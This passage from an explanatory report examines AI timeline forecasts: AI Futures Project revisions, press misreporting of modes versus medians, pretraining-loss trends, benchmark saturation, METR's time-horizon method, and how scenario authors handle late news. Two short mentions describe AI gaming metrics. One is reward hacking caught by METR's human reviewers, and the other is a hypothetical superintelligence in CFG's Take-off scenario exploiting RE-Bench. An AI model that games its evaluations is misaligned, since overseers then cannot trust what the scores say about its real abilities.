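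The group mentioned supporting evidence from outside the benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached an annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies whom the group respected still expected automated research even sooner than the group did, but it gave their claims only a little weight.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter since April. Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. Most of the work had gone into the model. They had come to think that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast, because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added one method that extrapolates AI revenue and another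 that extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

The simplest version of the uplift method has the same form as the formula for time horizons. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no benefit. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log2(19/1), or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

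There are only 4.2 doublings to go here, so an error of one month in the doubling time moves the date by about four months instead of more than twelve. The uplift at the milestone also has little effect, since using the full model's figure of 32 adds less than four months. The main weakness is the estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 came from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees, who may well be biased upwards, had reported an average of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. The new method extrapolates over fewer doublings than the old one, but it starts from a badly measured value, while the old method's starting point was fairly well measured.

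All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found surprising and somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because each method only sets how much progress an Automated Coder requires, and the rest of the model is the same. The authors remained very uncertain, with Lifland's 80% range running from June 2027 to October 2070, but they felt "somewhat more confident" than before. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again after inferring a speed-up that even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance.

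Changed modelling explains most of the move to later dates in 2025, and new evidence explains much of the move back to earlier dates in April 2026. The group's explanations suggest that its view of how research automation works changed more than AI progress itself did, so the dates alone could mislead a reader into thinking that progress slowed sharply and then recovered. These swings are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by that November, although the 2050 figure is reconstructed from a single probability.

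### How newspapers reported the December revision

In January 2026, several newspapers reported the December model as a retreat. The Guardian opened its story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, by saying that a leading expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than 2027, and that their forecast for superintelligence had slipped to 2034.

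The papers were right that the group's dates had moved later, but they overstated how far. At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single year in which they thought the milestone was most likely to arrive. The dates in the 2030s came from running the new model with every parameter at its median value. The dates differ partly because the authors changed their minds and partly because they were calculated as different statistics.

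A forecast can have both a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2029. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the probabilities add up to only 45% by the end of 2028, so the median falls in 2029. If a newspaper printed the most likely year in April and the median the following January, it would report a two-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

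Forecasts for AI milestones usually have this lopsided shape, because a milestone can arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. In Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder, the 40% of probability just before the median covers about two and a half years, while the 40% just after it covers more than forty years.

The date from a run with every parameter set to its median differs from both the mode and the median of the simulated dates. The group runs its model many times with different parameter values, and the median date across those runs can be far from the date in the median-parameter run. The December model seems to be an example. The group gives its date for full coding automation as 2032, but Lifland's median across the simulations was late 2030.

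According to the AI Futures Project, the newspapers made two further mistakes. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, although *AI 2027* had stressed their uncertainty several times. Several also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was showing results for Lifland's parameters, as stated in its top-left corner. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

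Comparing Kokotajlo's old median for AGI with his new one gives a smaller revision of two to three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. That is still a substantial delay, and a headline about a later date would have been fair. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It has since switched the website to Kokotajlo's parameters and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

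### A break in the trend

Forecasters can choose their statistics carefully and still be wrong because the trend changes. In November 2026 OpenAI published data that seem to show such a change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Pachocki released the company's own measurements as a first step.

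*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it would in five years at the old rate.

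No extrapolation from the data up to 2025 would have predicted this break. A trend line is fitted to all the past data, so a change in slope has little effect on it until several models have followed the new slope. The break came in February, but forecasters outside OpenAI could not see the figures until November. In 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his dates later partly because pretraining had slowed. That evidence was accurate at the time but became misleading within a year.

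The implications of the break for a forecast date are much less clear. Thirteen data points are few for fitting two slopes, and the later slope depends on the handful of models released in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units, which could affect the scores. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the break but considers it possible.

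The faster fall in loss could also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is cleared, whereas if AI is accelerating the research, the fast rate should continue or increase. The two explanations fit the 2026 data about equally well but imply very different dates, so models from the next year or so should be much more informative than those already in the chart.

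Loss is also a poor substitute for the time horizon in the date formula. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet in METR's revised estimates, the time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, nearly six doublings. If time horizons grew that much while loss barely changed, a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't imply a sevenfold acceleration in time horizons.

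Broader measures support this caution. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index breaks from its trend the way loss does, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. METR published this as a research note, with less review than its normal reports.

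Google DeepMind also reported steady progress in October 2026, with no significant speed-up in its own AI development, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. The company's position became less clear in late November, when The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

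DeepMind's steady index and OpenAI's loss data can both be right, because the two companies measured different things and a trend can break at different times in different laboratories. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year and still in use, argues that the frontier of the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models did, around the time of the first reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If so, an apparent second acceleration of the whole field could be one company catching up with a change that another had already made, and a forecaster who extrapolated a doubling of speed every year or so would be badly wrong.

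The choice of test matters as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best, but did find one on other metrics around the arrival of reasoning models. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such restrictions.

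These disagreements directly affect the value of d that a forecaster uses. If time horizons sped up by the factor of two that METR estimated for capabilities at Anthropic, the 69-month wait in the first example would fall to 35 months, or to between 23 and 53 months across METR's range. A forecaster who relied on DeepMind's index would leave it at 69. Averaging 35 and 69 gives 52 months, which neither body of evidence supports, so publishing both dates with the assumption behind each is more informative.

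## How benchmarks and definitions stop measuring progress

Forecasters can settle a disagreement about the doubling time only while someone can measure what is doubling. If a test becomes too easy, or a definition describes a kind of AI that nobody built, nobody can tell from events whether a projection that relies on it was right.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, is approaching saturation. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

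Test scores rarely rise in a straight line, so although a line through those two points reaches 100% in the summer of 2027, it is more realistic to extrapolate the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). These rose from −2.4 to 1.1, or about 0.16 a month. At that rate the best score would reach 90% in about seven months and 97% about eight months later. The score would rise by 16 points in the first period and only 7 in the second, so a reader of the chart might think that AI was slowing down when progress was just as fast. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that scores higher has probably memorised some of the mistakes.

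The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. It doesn't give scores much more room to rise, since the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. Scores on the refined questions also aren't comparable with the original 8%, so anyone who made a forecast about "Humanity's Last Exam" in 2025 now has to specify which version it refers to.

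CFG expected its chosen benchmark to saturate and included this in its scenarios. For each scenario, it estimated year by year how far AI would automate AI research, measured by scores on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven machine learning research tasks. A score of 0 matches the solution that participants start with, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. CFG's baseline was 0.75, Claude 3.5's score and the best in the original 2024 paper. CFG thought 2 was a plausible theoretical maximum but expected the benchmark to saturate before scores reached about 1.7.

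Comparable results were already becoming scarce when CFG finished writing. In early 2025 evaluators tested newer models on only some of the seven tasks and with restricted settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't beat 0.75. OpenAI's o4-mini seemed stronger, but no exact score was published, and one task may have produced most of the gain. CFG kept the 2024 baseline and estimated the 2025 scores itself. For its fastest scenario, Take-off, it used 1.21, the median forecast for the end of 2025 on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

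CFG's assumptions imply that RE-Bench would stay useful longest in the scenarios with the slowest progress. Its gradual scenarios add 0.05 to 0.1 a year, so scores would take more than nine years to rise from 0.75 to 1.7. Its faster scenarios mostly add 0.2 to 0.25 a year, so the same rise would take four or five years, or only about two from a score of 1.21. In Take-off, a superintelligence exploits the metric and exceeds the theoretical maximum, which makes the score least useful as a measure of progress in the scenario where research automation matters most. CFG says that the figures are only illustrative and that readers should compare the trends, which is reasonable, but the trends also flatten near the ceiling.

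RE-Bench tasks are also part of METR's time-horizon suite, which METR (2026) described in its February progress report as nearly saturated. This suggests that the RE-Bench tasks have little room left for improvement, but it doesn't give a score on CFG's scale. To find out which of CFG's curves is closest to reality, someone would have to run current models on all seven tasks under the 2024 conditions.

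### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon has no maximum, so it should stay useful longer than a percentage score. But METR can measure a model's time horizon only if it has tasks that the model fails.

To find out how long a task takes people, METR usually hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and asks them to finish it as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then tries the same task six times, and a program scores the result. Human reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the points without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

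P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, implying a β of about 0.86.

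The curve shows why strong models are hard to tell apart. With that β, a model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on about 65% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon on about 77%. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Even if all 31 took exactly eight hours, chance in which tasks were included would give each success rate a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The 12-point gap from doubling the time horizon is not much larger than the noise.

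More attempts at the same tasks would help only a little, because models tend to get the same result each time they attempt a task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

People often misread the figure as well. In a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for skilled outsiders, such as new hires, and someone who already knows the project would often need less time.

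### The shortage of long tasks

Testing long tasks on people takes a lot of expert time. Three successful attempts at a one-hour task take three hours, while three at a 40-hour task take three working weeks, not counting failed attempts. Long tasks are also hard to write, because each must be a coherent piece of work that can't simply be split up. METR points out that 1,000 one-hour maths problems are just a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

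Version 1.1, the January 2026 revision that changed METR's estimate of the trend, was partly an attempt to fix this. METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than before, and estimated the rest.

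METR also made new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had never been near the frontier. For the trend since 2019, METR therefore combined its new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Benchmark makers can't always test past models on the harder questions they write for future ones.

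The new tasks weren't hard enough for long. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. The newsletter Understanding AI observed that this made it difficult to put an upper bound on the model's abilities, and that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact. Cotra also didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

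With so few failures in the data, the result depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Because the error was larger for recent models, it affected the estimated doubling time as well as the latest horizons.

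At the start of September, almost four months after METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours, its page still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Readers therefore could not assume that the highest point on the chart represented the strongest public model. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity, so they aren't evidence that these models were too capable for its tests to measure.

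Some of the tasks METR added in November need judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these cover a part of research that automatically scored tests leave out, but people have to mark them, and markers can disagree or become stricter over time. That may make it harder for METR to put the results on one curve going back to 2019.

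Even a precise time horizon would measure performance on tidier tasks than most people do at work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found much lower performance on less structured tasks. The gap between measured horizons and real work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside two AI companies, and finds the extrapolations 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's.

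A constant factor of 33 would be easy to correct for, since it equals about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, four months is the wrong doubling time for real work, and a fixed correction won't work. Five months of data from one company is too little to settle this, and the METR side of the comparison is an extrapolation. Still, OpenAI's figure is probably more useful than a longer version of METR's test for forecasting when AI will replace programmers.

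### Definitions that fit the future badly

Forecasting questions need exact criteria so that everyone can agree on the outcome, but their writers have to choose those criteria before they know what kind of AI will arrive.

In 2020 Metaculus opened a question on when somebody would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The question requires a single, unified system that can do four things:

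- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
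- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from what is on the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The first criterion refers to a contest that last ran in 2019, and nobody ever won its silver prize. Whoever resolves the question now has to decide what counts as an equivalent test and how expert the judges should be. The Winograd criterion is still clear, but it describes a task that has been easy for language models for years.

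The limit on SAT exams in the training data made sense in 2020, when it ruled out a narrow system trained on past papers. Developers have since trained language models on a large part of the internet, which surely includes more than ten SAT exams, and they don't publish a full list of the training data. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the maths section, well above the required level. AI therefore met the criterion more than three years ago if the limit is read loosely, but hardly any modern language model qualifies if it is read strictly.

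The Atari criterion is ambiguous in a different way. It limits hours of play, but a language model has probably been trained on walkthroughs of the game before it starts playing. It is also unclear whether a model that writes a separate program to play the game still counts as one unified system. The date on which the question resolves could also depend on when a laboratory chooses to run the test on a 1980s video game. A forecaster who expects nobody to run it should therefore give a later date, whatever they think about AI.

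Scenario writers have the same difficulty. CFG counts an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, as "powerful" if its developer used more than 10^27 computing operations to train it. This threshold was convenient as long as training compute was a good guide to ability. The AI Futures Project now considers it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as one number that determines what a model can do. If developers find ways to train capable models with less compute, a dangerous open-weight model could exist without meeting CFG's definition.

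In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches a security level defined by the attackers it can keep out, such as criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. When the AI Futures Project assessed this in August 2026, it was unsure where AI agents belonged on the scale. It leaned towards saying that real companies had not reached the level, because they were not yet secure against such agents, but thought the answer might be different if it considered only the theft of models. Because the definition was written with human attackers in mind, the company in the story could also have passed or failed, depending on how one reads it.

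### Adding coding speed-up and revenue

The Automated Coder is a more durable milestone than most because it is defined by a choice a company would make, not by a test. But to predict when it will be reached, the AI Futures Project still needs something measurable to extrapolate. In August 2026 it added two methods, based on coding uplift and revenue, that don't require a supply of long tasks, but each has its own weaknesses.

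The simple uplift method gave a date of May 2028 using Kokotajlo's medians, which were a present uplift of 2, a threshold of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. Lifland and colleagues expect uplift to stay closer to exponential growth than time horizons will, but they concede time horizons are easier to measure.

That concession matters a good deal for the five-month doubling time. In surveys of Anthropic staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and the group's correction for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both felt growth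 was slower. The method gives November 2027 with a doubling time of 3.5 months, and spring 2027 with the uncorrected two months.

The group argues that bias among Anthropic's staff affects the doubling time only if the bias changes between surveys. This holds if people always exaggerate the excess over 1 by the same factor, but the first survey figure is so close to 1 that a small error in it noticeably changes the result. If the true value in the first survey was 1.15, the excess doubled 4.3 times instead of 3.6. The surveys also differ, since the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

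METR's November estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz explains that METR compared the recent pace of progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Kokotajlo's present uplift of 2 compares engineers who have AI with the same engineers without it, so METR's estimate does not confirm it.

A reader who commented on the August post made a more basic objection, that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can do without the engineers. Suppose AI does 95% of a team's former work instantly, and people still have to do the other 5%. The team is now 20 times faster, which is Kokotajlo's threshold, but it couldn't finish anything without the people. The group deals with this in its full model by assuming that AI can eventually do every coding task. That may be true, but surveys of how much faster people work can't show it.

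The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the index is now rising by 15 points a year. It expects revenue growth to slow, and uses a median estimate of five- to sevenfold growth a year. At those rates, each tenfold increase needed to reach the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder would take 14 to 17 months. Revenue can't saturate in the way a test can, and it doesn't require new tasks to be written. But nobody knows how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, and revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

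Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three methods, which is another reason, besides the shared model, to discount their agreement. Each method needs a threshold that nobody can observe yet, and someone who already expects the milestone around 2028 will tend to find a threshold reasonable if it leads to that date, even without calculating the result. The group admits it may have been subconsciously biased in this way. It tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his own uplift parameters.

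If each method has a typical error of σ and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of three methods has a typical error of

σ × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

If each method has a typical error of 18 months and the errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the error to about 10 months. With a correlation of 0.7, the error is still 16 months. The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration, but some correlation is inevitable when the methods share an author and most of the underlying model. Agreement between the methods would be stronger evidence if a different person had set the inputs for each one without seeing the other results.

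The forecasters' own dates also suggest that the inputs matter more than the method. In the August update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead each combined the same three methods and then adjusted the result. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder were still more than two years apart, with Halstead's, January 2029, in between.

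## How late developments are added after review has closed

Scenario teams and forecasters often learn something important after their reviewers have finished. They then have to decide whether to change a text that experts have already checked. A late addition can make a projection more current but less reliable.

### Five responses to late news

The simplest way to handle a late development is to leave it out and state the cutoff date. Reviewers will then have had a chance to comment on the whole text, but readers have to know what has happened since and work out which parts of the document it affects. It is reasonable to ask this of a specialist, but a minister's office may be using the document because nobody there follows AI closely.

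Authors can also attach a dated note. This leaves the reviewed text unchanged and shows readers what is new, but authors often don't update the rest of the document to match. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace of *AI 2027* on quantitative measures. A note directly below raises the figure to about 75% as of July. Further down, the post still uses 65% to estimate when AI might go from automating coding to superintelligence, so readers who want dates based on the 75% figure have to redo the calculation.

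Editing the affected passages makes the document read more smoothly, but readers can no longer tell which sentences outside reviewers have seen. The authors may also fail to check the new sentences against the passages they left unchanged.

When news undermines a whole storyline, the authors can rewrite that branch. This can take weeks, but it gives them room to make the new storyline coherent. Because review has closed, experts have not judged whether the new branch is plausible. Someone also needs to compare it with the other scenarios again, because it may now be too similar to one of them.

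The most drastic response is to discard the baseline, the central case that the authors measure everything else against, and start again. The whole document then reflects the news, but the authors lose most of their work and much of the value of the reviewers' comments. If the publication date is fixed, the new baseline also gets less checking than the old one. Economists who can rerun a model can do this more easily than people who write narratives.

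### Why a local edit can break a scenario

Under CFG's method, a small change can spread widely. Its scenarios started as the 512 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers to nine questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others. CFG looked for contradictions among pairs and triplets of answers. Each question belongs to 8 of the 36 possible pairs and 28 of the 84 possible triplets, so an event that changes one answer reopens up to 36 judgements about which answers are consistent with each other.

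Suppose news from China shows that the US has only a narrow lead. Under one of CFG's rules, a scenario can't have both a narrow US lead and a clear front-runner unless countries have agreed to coordinate AI development. A scenario without such an agreement therefore loses its front-runner. CFG also thinks a large lead gives a developer more time to make its AI safe and makes it easier for governments to intervene. If the leading company slowed down to work on safety in the old story, an editor who only adds a paragraph about Chinese competitors will leave it behaving as if it had none, so the story also needs a new reason for the company to slow down.

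CFG tried to choose nine factors that were as independent as possible, which limits this problem, but a narrative still has to connect them. Some of its scenarios also share the same opening until an event separates them, so any edit to that opening has to fit several stories.

CFG defines a narrow lead as less than one year in its list of factors, but as at least one year when explaining the rule about front-runners. The first definition is clearly the intended one, but someone updating the scenarios in a hurry could apply the rule backwards.

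### DeepSeek and the Paris summit in the CFG scenarios

CFG says it added two important developments, the release of DeepSeek's low-cost R1 model and the AI Action Summit in Paris, only in its final review rounds, "without structured external feedback". It explains that they happened after its cutoff date of April 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and the summit took place in February. Both came after the structured feedback sessions of November 2024, so CFG probably meant that they had missed those sessions rather than the cutoff.

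This error is worse than an ordinary slip because it is in the sentence that identifies the unreviewed material. Readers who take it literally will misunderstand either when the events happened or when CFG stopped taking in evidence. CFG says that even one or two months can substantially change projected trajectories. By that standard, the five months between the feedback sessions and the cutoff were long enough to justify another organised review.

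The summit seems to have led to only a small edit. In Plateau, the scenario in which AI hits technical limits, CFG writes that Europe has increased its AI investments since the summit. The story builds on this by having the top AI company in one EU country almost catch up with the American and Chinese leaders before the end of 2025.

DeepSeek had a larger effect. CFG saw that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were competitive and compared them with Llama 4, from the American company Meta. It concluded that the US lead might narrow and that AI development, including automated research, might spread across more developers and countries, so it wrote an updated ending for Take-off, its fastest scenario. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the month of the cutoff, so at least part of this reasoning dates from that month. A few experts were still sending comments then and may have seen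 the new ending, but CFG's statement that the update preserved "methodological rigor" is hard to reconcile with the lack of structured feedback on it.

The updated ending is probably Multipolar World, in which research automation speeds up through "fragmented, competitive progress". If so, a reviewer could have asked whether CFG's estimates of computing power still fitted it. CFG assumes that the largest training run in Take-off grows by a factor of 3.5 a year at first and more slowly later. It lists adjustments for several endings but none for Multipolar World. If many developers competed for chips, however, the largest training run might well be smaller than if one company led. CFG may have had a good answer to this, but people outside CFG had no organised opportunity to raise the question.

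Events have partly supported the weight that the new ending gave to DeepSeek. In December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models. That is a narrow US lead by CFG's definition, at least if one ignores the stronger models that leading companies have not released. The expectation that development would become more widely distributed looks weaker. The strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside these companies. DeepSeek's release was good evidence that Chinese developers could stay close to the frontier, but much weaker evidence that frontier development would become more widely distributed. The ending could still prove right, because it mostly concerns the years after 2027.

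### The note on o3 in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, had a similar problem and less time to solve it. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and the UK government (2025) published the report 55 days later, on 29 January. Between those dates, OpenAI released early test results for o3, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science.

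Bengio (2025), the chair of *International AI Safety Report*, added a separate note before the key findings. He gives the date on which writing ended and reports that o3 achieved a breakthrough on a test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He adds that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world. He asks readers to remember, when they read the risk assessments, that AI has gained capabilities since they were written. Daggers in the main text point to the note from several affected statements, including the one that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

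This was a better solution than CFG's for a document with so many authors. Readers can see that the chair wrote the note and that the main text came first. The daggers also reduce the usual risk that someone reading only one chapter will miss the update. But Bengio listed risks that o3 might affect, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, without saying how much any assessment should change. He could hardly have said how much without reopening the discussion among the experts, and the report was due before the Paris summit in February.

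The note also mentions DeepSeek's R1, but only as an example of researchers making AI cheaper to use. That limited conclusion needed much less review than CFG's new ending. The authors later began to publish interim updates as well, because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report to track (Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

### How the IMF replaced its baseline

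Economic forecasters have long faced a version of this problem. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had nearly finished the forecasts for its April 2025 *World Economic Outlook* when the US announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April. The IMF abandoned those forecasts and produced new ones in less than ten days, a process that usually takes more than two months. It published a "reference forecast" in place of its usual baseline, taking account of the tariffs announced up to 4 April.

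On 9 April, the US suspended many of the new tariffs for 90 days and raised those on China further. This made the IMF's reference forecast out of date almost two weeks before its publication on 22 April. The IMF dealt with this by publishing three forecasts of global growth. The forecast from before the tariffs put growth in 2025 at 3.2%. The reference forecast and a model-based estimate that included the 9 April changes both put it at 2.8%.

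In October, the IMF forecast growth of 3.2% for 2025, the same as in the discarded forecast. Many tariffs had ended up lower than first announced, and companies had rushed to import goods before they took effect, so the IMF hadn't necessarily overreacted in April. But the return to 3.2% shows why it was right to print the old forecast as well. Readers could see how much of the downgrade came from the tariffs, and they had a forecast to return to if the policy changed.

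Scenario authors can copy the IMF's practice of keeping the old version more easily than its speed in producing a new one. The IMF has economists who produce these forecasts several times a year and models they can rerun. Its new forecast also kept most of what the IMF already knew about each economy. CFG would have had to rewrite stories for ten endings.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The AI Futures Project's revision of November 2026 was faster still. It drew on many kinds of evidence, but METR's report on Anthropic influenced it most. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks,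 training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its findings on 5 November.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The size of the acceleration depends on the method of analysis.

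| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of the speed-up since October 2025, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Speed-up in AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | A majority, perhaps about 80% |

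METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, Anthropic's real acceleration would be smaller than it looks. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The share due to AI is the least certain figure in the table. METR calls it a guess and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this. Anthropic also removed estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying they could help other developers. Readers might have disagreed even without the redactions, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible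 interpretations. METR also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

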